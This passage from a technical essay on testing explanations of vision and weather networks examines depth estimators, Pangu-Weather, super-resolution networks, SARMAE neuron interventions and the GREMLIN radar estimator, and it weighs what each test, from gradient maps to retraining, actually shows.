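If a network uses position, it also needs an estimate of the horizon's height, which changes when the camera tilts. Van Dijk and de Croon imitated a tilt of 2–3 degrees by cropping each picture up to 30 pixels higher or lower. All four networks responded to the shift but underestimated it. Van Dijk and de Croon's earlier preprint gives a slope of 0.71 for MonoDepth, meaning that the horizon in the depth map moved by only 71% of the true amount. The slope was 0.60 on uncropped pictures, but errors in measuring the true horizon could have lowered that figure. Cropping avoids this problem because the experimenter knows the exact shift.

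The error could be serious for distant cars. With the camera in the example, a car 50 metres away touches the ground 22.4 pixels below the horizon. If a network missed 29% of a 30-pixel shift, it would misplace the horizon by 8.7 pixels, and the position formula would put the car at about 36 or 82 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. The estimated distances of cars in the cropped pictures did change with the tilt, as expected.

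Van Dijk and de Croon then examined how MonoDepth detects an object. A fridge and a dog pasted onto the road were missing from its depth map, but both appeared when a black shadow was added underneath, although the fridge appeared only up to the edge between its doors. They then varied the brightness and thickness of an object's bottom edge in 60 scenes. With a black edge at least 13 pixels thick, the estimated distance was on average within 10% of the estimate for a realistic object. A white edge did not work, even though it contrasted with the road about as strongly. MonoDepth therefore seems to rely on a dark area beneath the object, probably because nearly every car in KITTI has a shadow there. A box test that covered the shadow would have shown that the area mattered, but not that its darkness was the reason.

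These experiments do not show what causes this behaviour. Van Dijk and de Croon suggest that the training images may vary too little, or that convolutional networks may handle changes in position better than changes in size. Pasted objects also differ somewhat from the training data, although results on the control set suggest that this did little harm in three of the networks.

### Newer depth networks

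Mortimer and Wünsche (2023), in *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated the experiment on MonoDepth and on DPT, a transformer. Changing only an object's size had no effect on either network. DPT still used the point where an object touches the ground, but relied on it less, and it detected the fridge without a shadow.

The comparison can't show that the transformer design made the difference, because DPT was trained on a much larger mixture of datasets before its final training on KITTI. It also can't rule out convolution as the reason for ignoring size, because this version of DPT begins with a convolutional network.

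DPT's design is still the basis of Depth Anything and other general-purpose depth models, according to *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026). But these models were trained on different data, which may matter more than the design, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full experiment on a depth model from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026), which tested whether models could tell which of two objects is closer as the cues in the picture varied. Depth Anything V2 did better on real images and when more cues were present. This is consistent with a model that combines cues, but it doesn't show which cue determines the output when cues conflict.

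Researchers have recently run conflict tests on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) found that many of these models use vertical position as a shortcut for depth, and that some also made more mistakes when the farther object looked larger. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a design that would suit depth networks well. It varies depth, size and vertical position independently in computer-generated scenes, then checks the apparent size and position in the finished image. Because the scenes are computer-generated, the true distance of every object is known, whereas van Dijk and de Croon could measure only relative distances.

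### Disturbances in a weather model

In weather forecasting, we can use physics to predict how the output should respond to a designed input. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested Pangu-Weather, a transformer that forecasts global weather. They added a local disturbance to an average state of the atmosphere and watched it spread. They expected an immediate global response, since nothing in the training prevents distant places from affecting one another instantly.

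The average state itself changes when the model runs, which would obscure the effect of the disturbance. Hakim and Masanam therefore calculated the change for the undisturbed average x̄ and subtracted it at every step:

next state = N(x) − (N(x̄) − x̄)

where N is the model and x is the current state. If the model would warm the average state by 1 degree in one place, for example, they take away 1 degree there after each step. With no disturbance, x equals x̄ and nothing changes, so any later change comes from the disturbance.

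One experiment created an area of low pressure about halfway up the atmosphere, without the winds that normally circle it. Meteorologists measure such a low by how far it lowers the height at which the pressure is 500 hPa.

| Time | Height at the centre, relative to average | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −100 m | None |
| 1 hour | −89 m | About 5 m/s, blowing into the low |
| 3 hours | −74 m | Up to about 10 m/s, turning clockwise |
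| 6 hours | −58 m | Nearly parallel to the height contours |

Physics predicts this sequence, because air starts to flow into the low and the Earth's rotation turns it until it circles the centre. A network that had only learned that winds circle lows would presumably have added circling winds at once. Pangu-Weather consists of separately trained networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so the sequence is also evidence that three of them learned compatible behaviour.

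In another experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed lows of different strengths over the tropical Atlantic. Those weaker than about 5 hPa did not intensify, while stronger ones grew rapidly into hurricanes. A single saliency map could not have revealed this threshold, because it describes the response to only one input. When they set the humidity to zero, a low that had become a hurricane in the earlier run decayed. This is physically correct, since hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour. But air with no moisture is far outside the training data, so this experiment has the same weakness as a box test with a fill of zero. Reducing the humidity in steps would have been more informative.

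A steady heating of 0.1 degrees a day in the tropics and a disturbance of the winter jet stream over the Pacific also had realistic effects, which spread outwards from the source. Hakim and Masanam conclude that the model has encoded realistic physics. But they chose the four experiments subjectively and compared the results with theory and earlier studies, not with the same experiments in a physics-based model. The results agreed mostly in pattern and direction.

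It also may not hold for much smaller disturbances. In physics-based models, tiny errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two (the butterfly effect). *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) found that none of the AI weather models it tested reproduced this growth, although they responded to larger disturbances much as the physics-based models did.

Other AI weather models would not necessarily pass either. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave four of them perfect information about temperature, wind or pressure during a forecast and checked whether their other variables also improved. Two general-purpose models spread the correction sensibly, even in the tropics. A graph-based model did worst and became unstable in one setting. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes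 more extreme tests, such as placing patches of swell on an otherwise calm ocean, for which theory again provides the expected response.

### What retraining measures

Restricted retraining means training a new network without some input or ability and comparing its performance with the original's. Examples include ROAR and dos Santos Silva and Comin's use of small training patches for blood vessels. Retraining and a box test can give very different results for the same input.

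Suppose a network has to estimate a quantity t that averages 0 and has a variance of 100. It receives two measurements of t, A and B, each with an independent error of variance 1, and averages them. The mean squared error is then as follows:

| Test | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Original network, both measurements | 0.5 |
| Original network, A replaced by its average of 0 | 25.25 |
| New network trained on B alone | About 1 |

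The original network takes half of its answer from A, so hiding A badly damages its output. A new network trained without A learns to use B instead. Both results are correct, but the box test describes only the original network, while retraining shows only that the task hardly needs A.

If the original network ignored A, a network retrained without A could compute the same function and perform just as well. A clear drop in performance after retraining is therefore evidence that the original used A, provided the new training went equally well. If performance does not drop, we cannot tell whether the original used A.

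Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution*, compared networks with and without a particular ability. "Blind" super-resolution networks have to sharpen pictures without being told how the pictures were damaged. Many have two branches, one that estimates the damage and one that restores the picture. Xie and colleagues trained single-branch networks of similar size and computing cost to replace two such designs, DAN and DASR:

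| Design | Damage | PSNR with two branches (dB) | PSNR with one branch (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Blur | 26.17 | 26.18 |
| DAN | Blur and noise | 27.34 | 27.29 |
| DASR | Blur | 27.52 | 27.57 |
| DASR | Blur and noise | 25.12 | 25.14 |

None of the differences reaches 0.06 dB, so good restoration does not require a separate branch for estimating damage. But the original DAN and DASR may still depend heavily on their branches. The single-branch networks may also still estimate the damage, since the damaged picture contains the information. Testing whether a network needs that information requires removing the information itself, because removing a component only tests whether the network needs that component.

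### What the internal features separate

In *Discovering Distinctive "Semantics" in Super-Resolution Networks* (2021), Liu, Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind HIMOSA, looked for signs that super-resolution networks distinguish kinds of damage internally. They gave a network clean, blurred and noisy versions of the same photographs, took the feature maps from a deep layer and plotted them as points on a plane, with similar ones close together. In SRGAN, a super-resolution network trained only on clean, shrunken pictures, the points grouped by type of damage rather than by what the photographs showed. In a classifier tested with the same kinds of damage, they grouped by object.

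Not every super-resolution network behaves like this. SRResNet, when trained to minimise squared error, showed the grouping only if it had a connection that adds an enlarged copy of the input to its output. SRGAN, which is trained against a second network that is itself trained to distinguish SRGAN's output from real photographs, showed the grouping with or without the connection. The two versions of SRResNet did the same task and used the same training pictures, which illustrates why a retrained network is a poor guide to the inside of the original.

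The grouping became stronger during training, while SRResNet's PSNR rose by 2.87 dB. Liu and colleagues conclude that a well-trained network is a good descriptor of damage. A simple classifier using SRGAN's features identified the type of damage in 96% of pictures from another collection. This shows that the features contain the information, but not that the network uses it to restore pictures. Noise and blur alter nearly every part of an image, so they could leave a strong trace in the features even if later layers did not use it.

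To test use, someone has to change the internal units. Xie and colleagues did this with a version of integrated gradients that follows a path through a network's weights instead of its input. The baseline is a network that can enlarge clean pictures but can't remove blur or noise. They trained this network further until it could do both, then gave each weight a score:

(final weight − baseline weight) × average gradient of the error along the path between them

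Comparing the scores on blurred and noisy pictures identified the filters that mattered most for each kind of damage. With the top 1% of filters for blur disabled, the network stopped removing blur but still removed noise. Disabling the top 1% for noise had the opposite effect. Both results are needed because, if only deblurring had failed, it might simply have been more fragile than denoising. The network had thus developed partly separate routes for the two kinds of damage, despite having only one branch. It is still not known whether DAN and DASR work the same way.

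### Restoring activations damaged by speckle

Instead of disabling units, an experimenter can give them values from another run. The usual procedure is:

1. Run the network on a clean image and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on a damaged version of the same image.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but overwrite the chosen units with their clean values and let the rest of the network continue as usual.
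4. Measure how much of the lost quality returns.

Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, applied neuron interventions to SARMAE, a transformer for radar images. Speckle is the grainy noise in such images. SARMAE sees 49 of an image's 196 patches and reconstructs the rest. They generated artificial scenes of edges, stripes and blocks so that they knew the correct picture, then measured how closely the reconstructed patches correlated with it. In one group of 72 scenes, the correlation was 0.951 for clean inputs and 0.678 with speckle. Restoring certain neurons raised it to 0.801, recovering 45% of the loss.

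They compared two main ways of choosing the neurons. Sensitivity is the size of the change that speckle causes in a neuron's activation. Attribution multiplies the change needed to return to the clean value by the gradient of the reconstruction score, so it is an internal counterpart of gradient times input. To see how they can differ, let the score be 4b − 0.1a, where a and b are two units:

| Unit | Clean value | Value with speckle | Sensitivity | Attribution | Score after restoring it |
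|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| b | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

The score with speckle is 1.5. Unit a reacts much more strongly than unit b, but restoring b improves the score five times as much. Attribution predicts the gain exactly here because the score is a weighted sum. In a real network, attribution only estimates the gain, so the intervention is necessary.

Singh and Krishna ranked the 3,072 neurons in part of SARMAE's first block on one set of scenes and tested the highest-ranked on new ones:

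| Ranking | Loss recovered by 32 neurons | Loss recovered by 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 32.4% | 44.7% |
| Sensitivity | 21.5% | 29.1% |
| Random (three sets) | – | 0.2–5.1% |

Attribution was clearly better than sensitivity, with 95% intervals for 64 neurons of 41.5–47.9% against 26.5–31.7%, though sensitivity still did far better than chance. But attribution had an advantage because it uses the gradient of the same score that the test measures, while sensitivity ignores the output. The result supports using gradients to find candidates for this particular score.

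Restoring the 36 neurons that Singh and Krishna found to prefer speckle to similar patterns made the reconstruction slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5%. Pictures of what activates these neurons might have seemed to explain convincingly how SARMAE deals with speckle, but they would have pointed to the wrong neurons to repair. The same caution applies to the groups that Liu and colleagues found, since features that distinguish types of damage need not be the ones that remove it.

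The most informative control tested whether any large change to the 64 neurons would help. Singh and Krishna overwrote them with clean activations from either the correct scene or a different one, adjusting the two changes to be the same size. Activations from the correct scene recovered 44.4% of the loss, while those from the wrong scene increased it by 20.2%. The neurons therefore carry information about the particular scene. Replacing their activations with averages also lowered the correlation on clean images by 0.042, so they are not a dedicated repair mechanism. Control sets of neurons had almost no effect.

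To trace the route further, they restored the 64 neurons but held other units at the values they had with speckle. If the benefit depends on those units, holding them should remove it. Holding the 36 speckle-specific neurons left 96.5% of the gain. However, restoring the 64 neurons had changed these 36 relatively little, so holding them reversed a smaller change, and the control sets for this test matched their number but not the size of the change. Each of SARMAE's attention heads has a pattern that determines where it takes information from and values that determine what it passes on. Holding the values in three of the decoder's heads removed 37.4% of the gain, while holding their patterns, in a separate group of scenes, removed only 0.3%. Part of the repair thus works by changing what these heads pass on.

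An intervention of this kind needs a clean and a damaged version of the same input, and it creates combinations of activations that may never occur in normal use. It also identifies only one route through one network. In a second transformer, trained on ordinary photographs, restoring activations worked best in the third block instead of the first. Even within SARMAE, the route depends on the output. When Singh and Krishna used the network's features to classify land cover, restoring the whole layer gave a clear improvement, but restoring the same 64 neurons did not.

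## What should one believe when the tests disagree?

Researchers have tested GREMLIN with gradients, LRP, activation maximisation, designed inputs and retraining, and the results seem to conflict. Plain gradient maps highlight lightning in almost every image, LRP maps sometimes highlight cloud edges, and activation maximisation produced nothing that looks like weather. Hilburn, Ebert-Uphoff and Miller (2020) report most of these tests in *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator*, and Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn report the others. Much of the conflict disappears when we consider what each test measures, but some of the published conclusions are much better supported than others.

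### What GREMLIN does

Weather radar shows where rain and hail are falling, but mountains block its beam and few radars cover the ocean. Satellites cover these areas, but their infrared images mostly show the tops of clouds. GREMLIN uses three infrared channels and a map of recent lightning from the GOES-16 satellite to estimate composite reflectivity, the strongest radar echo at any height above each point. Reflectivity is measured in dBZ, a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 10 dBZ means an echo ten times as strong.

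The images are 256×256 pixels, and each pixel is 3 km wide. Hilburn and colleagues used 1,798 samples from April to June 2019 for training and 448 from July for validation. They chose places and times with many reports of tornadoes, hail or damaging wind, so their results apply to warm-season storms in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains.

GREMLIN is an encoder-decoder with three pooling steps, no skip connections and 47,457 trainable parameters. Strong echoes are rare, and a network trained on the ordinary squared error underestimates them. Hilburn and colleagues therefore multiplied each squared error by

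e^(5y⁴)

where y is the true reflectivity divided by 60 dBZ. A squared error at 60 dBZ counts about 148 times as much as one at 0 dBZ, but at 30 dBZ only 1.4 times as much. On the validation samples, the root-mean-square error was 5.29 dBZ.

### Two heatmaps and two questions

Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn use the term "saliency map" only for the plain gradient map, although LRP maps are saliency maps too. Their gradient maps pointed to lightning for every sample, so they conclude that the gradient failed to identify GREMLIN's other strategies.

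That is true, but the gradient maps weren't wrong. They show what would raise the estimate most, not what produced it.

Radar data may explain why lightning dominated the maps. In *GREMLIN*, a doctoral dissertation about the network, Hilburn (2023) fitted curves to the average reflectivity at different values of each input. Reflectivity rose roughly as the 0.1 power of the amount of lightning. This curve reaches about 63% of its full height at 1% of the lightning scale, so a network that fits the data has to respond steeply to the first trace of lightning. Rescaling an input would also change how influential its channel looks in a gradient map. One unit on GREMLIN's input scale is about 50 lightning groups per square kilometre in five minutes, or 100 degrees in the longwave infrared channel.

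For the LRP maps, Hilburn and colleagues chose an output pixel close to strong lightning. In the lightning channel, relevance fell only on pixels with lightning, and in the infrared channels it concentrated at the same places. When they set the whole lightning channel to zero and made the map again, the relevance moved to the infrared channels, where it followed the cloud edges. They found the same behaviour for many other samples and output pixels, and concluded that GREMLIN uses lightning when there is some nearby and cloud edges when there is none.

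Part of this result follows from the method. A pixel without lightning has the value 0, so the method can't assign it any relevance, whatever the network has learned. The infrared channels have a milder form of the same bias. Hilburn and colleagues scaled a longwave temperature of 200 K to 1 and 300 K to 0, so cold cloud tops can receive large shares of the relevance while warm ground receives almost none.

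The maps can also be read in more than one way. In the 2020 account, the relevance after the erasure closely resembles the strongest edges. Hilburn (2023) describes the relevance for the same sample and output pixel as covering both the edges and the coldest cloud tops. These descriptions imply different strategies, and comparing pictures by eye did not settle which one GREMLIN uses.

As noted earlier, the LRP rule with α = 1 and β = 0 can also lose information about the later layers. GREMLIN's seven convolutional layers may be enough for this to happen, although it has no fully connected layers to speed up the loss. Scrambling the last layers' weights and recomputing the maps would help show whether it does happen, but neither of the 2020 papers reports this test.

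The LRP maps varied more than the gradient maps, which is a reason to investigate them further but not to believe them. A method that multiplies by the input will produce different maps for different inputs even if the network treats them all alike.

### How far GREMLIN can see

Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn give GREMLIN's theoretical receptive field as 48×48 pixels, while Hilburn and colleagues say the effective field stays within 53×53. The figures measure different things, since the first is a limit calculated from the layers and the second is the size of a square drawn around the visible influence.

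If each upsampling step copies its cells, counting back through the layers gives an input region 46 pixels wide for half of the output positions and 54 pixels wide for the other half. The width varies because output pixels line up differently with the pooling blocks. On this count, GREMLIN can't respond to anything more than 28 pixels, or 84 km, to the north, south, east or west of the point it is estimating. This rules out any explanation that involves the shape of a whole storm system.

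To see how training changes the effective field, Hilburn and colleagues compared an untrained network with three others trained for different lengths of time. Influence was most spread out before training. It gathered at the centre early in training, then spread out again somewhat by the end. The four networks began with different random weights, which could explain some of the differences, but Hilburn and colleagues say that many more experiments showed the same trend.

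The researchers measured influence with SmoothGrad, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 to inputs that range from 0 to 1. They deliberately used five to ten times the usually recommended amount of noise so that the result would depend less on the particular image. But the averaged gradients then describe how GREMLIN responds to images that are nearly pure noise, and its effective receptive field on a real storm could be wider or narrower.

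### Artificial storms and adversarial patterns

The LRP maps suggested that GREMLIN uses cloud edges, and Hilburn and colleagues tested this with designed inputs. They built artificial storms from two overlapping blobs of cold cloud. The larger blob stands for the anvil, the broad sheet of cloud that spreads out at the top of a thunderstorm. The smaller one stands for the overshooting top, a dome where the strongest updraught pushes above the anvil. The coldness of each blob follows the formula

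exp(−uᵖ)

where u is the squared distance from the centre, scaled by the size of the blob, and p sets the sharpness of the edge:

| | Coldness at u = 0.5 | Coldness at u = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| p = 10 | 0.999 | 0 |

When the sharpness parameter p is 1, the temperature changes gradually across the blob, while at p = 10 it is nearly flat inside and changes abruptly at the edge. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn report a search over more than 45,000 combinations of size, shape, position and sharpness. The storms with the highest radar estimates all had very sharp edges on both blobs, the anvil and the overshooting top. Hilburn and colleagues found that echoes of 35 dBZ appeared only if p was at least 1 for the anvil or much higher for the overshooting top.

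This is better evidence than the heatmaps, because the search changed the input and measured the output. But raising p from 1 to 10 not only sharpens a storm's edges but also makes the area that reaches at least 90% of the full coldness 7.6 times as large. The extra very cold cloud could raise the estimate too. Varying sharpness while keeping the coldest area constant would separate the two explanations. The highest estimate came from a storm with p = 10 for both blobs, the top of the range that Hilburn and colleagues tried, so the search doesn't show whether the response eventually levels off.

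The storms with weak responses mostly looked unphysical. Hilburn and colleagues conclude that GREMLIN responds strongly only to patterns that look like weather, though they allow that a cleverly constructed counterexample might fool it. But activation maximisation always gave Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn adversarial examples instead of physically meaningful patterns.

The two results are compatible, because the searches covered different inputs. The artificial storms were all made of two blobs, so that search could never have found an adversarial speckle pattern. Activation maximisation could change every pixel separately, though it also has difficulty with regression outputs. One can reasonably conclude that, among storms made of two blobs, GREMLIN responds more strongly to realistic ones, but this gives no assurance about other inputs, such as images from a faulty sensor.

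### Retraining without surroundings or lightning

To find out what information the task requires, Hilburn and colleagues trained simpler networks. They removed the surroundings by shrinking every filter from 3×3 to 1×1, so that the network had to estimate each pixel from the input at that pixel alone. They also withheld some of the channels. The errors at the highest reflectivities were:

| Information available | Root-mean-square error |
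|---|---|
| Infrared, one pixel at a time | Up to 25 dBZ |
| Infrared and lightning, one pixel at a time | 15 dBZ |
| Infrared and lightning, with surroundings (GREMLIN) | 12 dBZ |

The dBZ scale is logarithmic, so an error of 25 dBZ means the echo strength is off by a factor of about 316, and an error of 12 dBZ by a factor of about 16.

Surrounding pixels and lightning data can partly replace each other. In one July scene, a network that received only the longwave channel, one pixel at a time, detected none of the echoes above 35 dBZ. With surrounding pixels, it detected 24% of them, and adding lightning data more than doubled that share. But without surrounding pixels, lightning data slightly increased the error for echoes between 20 and 35 dBZ.

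If everything else stays the same, the 1×1 network has only 5,473 parameters, about a ninth as many as GREMLIN. That is still plenty for calculating one number from four, so its larger errors probably come from losing the surrounding pixels rather than from having fewer parameters. Since no network limited to single pixels is likely to match GREMLIN, GREMLIN must use the surrounding pixels.

Hilburn and colleagues conclude that infrared edges carry more information about strong echoes than the infrared values themselves. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a 3×3 filter can do more than detect edges. It can also average neighbouring pixels, respond to texture or correct for misalignment. Misalignment is plausible here because the satellite views the storms at an angle and wind shear tilts them. Hilburn and colleagues think that GREMLIN learned to shift features sideways to compensate.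 They could isolate the value of edges by giving the 1×1 network the edge strength at each pixel as an extra input and checking how much of its difference from the 3×3 network disappears.

### What stands without LRP

Setting the LRP maps aside leaves the following evidence for the main conclusions:

| Conclusion | Other evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| GREMLIN uses the surroundings of a pixel | Retraining | Strong |
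| GREMLIN uses lightning to estimate strong echoes | Retraining, gradient maps | Strong |
| Sharper cloud edges raise the estimate | Artificial storms | Moderate, because the coldest area also grew |
| Edges matter more than infrared values | Retraining, but it restored every use of surroundings | Weak |
| Lightning changes how GREMLIN uses the infrared channels | None of the 2020 tests | Open |

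The last conclusion is the most interesting one, because Hilburn and colleagues present it as GREMLIN's way of combining its two kinds of data. It is also easy to test without a heatmap. The user takes one scene, makes versions with and without lightning and with cold or warm cloud at the same place, and calculates

T(cold, lightning) − T(warm, lightning) − T(cold, none) + T(warm, none)

If GREMLIN adds the contributions of cold cloud and lightning, the result is zero. For example, if cold cloud contributes 20 dBZ and lightning 30 dBZ, the estimates with both, with lightning only, with cold cloud only and with neither give 50 − 30 − 20 + 0 = 0. A positive result would mean that cold cloud raises the estimate more when there is lightning. Hilburn and colleagues already had two of the four versions they needed, the real scenes and the same scenes with the lightning erased. But they describe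 only how the LRP map changed and don't report how much the estimate fell.

### Later work on GREMLIN

Hilburn's dissertation investigates how GREMLIN uses the area around each pixel. Hilburn applied four fixed filters to each of the four inputs at four resolutions, producing 64 numbers per pixel. One filter keeps the value itself, two detect edges in different directions, and one detects spots. A linear regression on these numbers, their squares and their products came close to GREMLIN's accuracy with 2,144 terms, compared with GREMLIN's 47,457 parameters, but it underestimated the strongest echoes.

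Hilburn then grouped the pixels by one or two of the 64 numbers and averaged the radar data and GREMLIN's estimates in each group. The averages suggested five strategies that LRP had not revealed. For example, GREMLIN's estimates were higher where the infrared edges faced southwest, and where a cold pixel had warmer surroundings. *Understanding Spatial Context in Convolutional Neural Networks using Explainable Methods* (2023), the journal version of this work, concludes that the earlier explanation methods missed several strategies.

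It may be right that they missed some, but averages can't show that GREMLIN uses these five. An accurate network will reproduce the averages in the radar data whichever inputs it relies on. If GREMLIN ignored the direction of edges, but southwest edges tended to occur near lightning, its average estimate would still be higher at southwest edges. Hilburn warns that a simple model may not work in the same way as a complex one with similar accuracy, and takes the matching averages as evidence that the two behave alike. The averages do show that the outputs are similar, but two models can produce similar outputs while using the input differently.

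Another of the five strategies is that strong echoes are more likely when cold cloud and lightning occur together than when either occurs alone. A network that only added up the two kinds of evidence would also behave this way, as in the example with 50, 30 and 20 dBZ, so this strategy does not confirm the LRP finding about lightning and infrared.

On average, GREMLIN's estimates were lower when cold cloud filled the whole neighbourhood than when there were warmer pixels nearby. If a larger area of cold cloud raised the estimate, we would expect the opposite. Sharp edges therefore better explain the results for the artificial storms, although this evidence also comes from averages over real scenes.

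Flipping real scenes from west to east would test the claim about direction, because it would change only the directions and leave the clouds, temperatures and lightning the same. If GREMLIN relies on southwest edges, its estimates for a flipped scene should be weaker than the mirror image of its original estimates. If the echoes instead kept their strength but moved sideways, that would suggest GREMLIN had learned to correct for misalignment.

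The answer matters more now that people can view GREMLIN's estimates for places unlike those it learned from. CIRA, the research institute behind the network, announced in *GREMLIN in SLIDER* (2024) that estimates are available for the full area that the eastern and western GOES satellites observe. Hilburn suspects that the preference for southwest edges reflects the usual wind shear over the United States and may not hold in the tropics. In a larger evaluation across seasons and regions of the contiguous United States, Hilburn also found errors related to surface temperature, and a relationship between lightning and radar echoes that varied with moisture. GREMLIN's reliance on lightning could therefore cause errors elsewhere, even though it is physically reasonable for the storms in the training data.

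The explanations don't automatically apply to other networks for the same task either. *SRViT* (2024) introduces a transformer that estimates low and medium reflectivities better than a U-Net but high ones worse, and says its gradient-based maps provide valuable meteorological insights. Those maps need the same checks as GREMLIN's, because a transformer can use distant parts of the image that are outside GREMLIN's receptive field.

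### Weighing several tests together

When two tests disagree, the user should first check that they explain the same target region and are meant to measure the same thing. GREMLIN's gradient and LRP maps looked contradictory mainly because gradients measure sensitivity, while LRP is meant to measure contribution. The user has to decide which test to believe only if both are meant to measure the same thing.

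It also helps to decide before running a test what result would count against the hypothesis. Hilburn and colleagues already suspected that GREMLIN relied on edges when they compared its LRP maps with edge maps. But within 84 km of a thunderstorm, much of the image is lightning, cloud edge or cold cloud top, so almost any heatmap would have matched at least one of these. A stricter test would be to predict how much relevance should fall on the 10% of pixels with the strongest edges, then compare that share with the share in maps from an untrained network.

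Several tests that agree are stronger evidence than one, provided they don't share a weakness. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and a test gives a result that is three times as likely if it is true as if it is false. The probability rises to 75%. A second, independent result of the same strength raises it to 90%. But if the second test would have repeated the first result whether or not the hypothesis was true, the probability stays at 75%.

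The LRP maps with and without lightning are not independent in this sense, because both use the rule that ignores negative contributions. GREMLIN's gradient maps and effective receptive fields are not independent either, because both depend on derivatives. Retraining and the artificial storms have much less in common with LRP, so when they support a conclusion, they add more evidence than another LRP map would.

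Users should generally give more weight to tests that keep the input realistic. Erasing lightning keeps it fairly realistic, since most pixels have none, although a violent storm without lightning is unusual. Adding noise as large as the whole input range is much less realistic. A pattern from activation maximisation is the least realistic of the three and is very weak evidence of how GREMLIN handles ordinary storms. It is more useful for finding out whether strange inputs can cause a large error.

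Finally, a heatmap should be used to make a prediction that could turn out to be false. The prediction about the artificial storms was of this kind, because the estimates might have stayed the same as the edges became sharper. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn describe interpretation as a repeated process in which experts form hypotheses and design experiments to test them. They suggest grouping samples by true value, location, season, time of day or type of weather. The user can form a hypothesis on some groups and test it on others, which makes it less likely that a coincidence in a few striking images will be mistaken for the network's strategy.

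### Choosing a test and a cross-check

The table matches common questions with a suitable test. The cross-check should fail for different reasons than the test itself.

| Question | Suitable test | Main way it misleads | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which small change would move this output most? | Plain gradient map | Users mistake sensitivity for contribution | Make the change and run the network again |
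| Which parts of this image account for the output? | Box test with at least two fills | It misses redundant evidence, and the fill can create false effects | Hide several patches together, or use integrated gradients with a stated baseline |
| Does a part of the image improve the result? | Box test that measures the error | Small effects can be positive or negative by chance | Repeat with many replacement patches |
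| How far can an output pixel see? | Theoretical field, then gradients on many real images | The effective field depends on the cut-off and the image | Change distant pixels and measure the output |
| Which property of the picture matters? | Designed inputs | Other properties change at the same time | Vary those properties separately, then compare matched real images |
| What information does the task require? | Restricted retraining | It describes new networks, which may use other evidence | Repeat with different random weights, and run a box test on the original |
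| What does a hidden unit respond to? | Natural examples cropped to the receptive field | Things that occur together are hard to separate | Predict the unit's response to new or edited images |
| Which internal units carry the information? | Restoring or disabling activations | It creates unusual combinations of activations | Use activations from the wrong scene as a control |
| Does a saliency map depend on training? | Scrambling the weights, starting with the last layer | Random speckle can pass | Check that the output changed, and compare signed maps |
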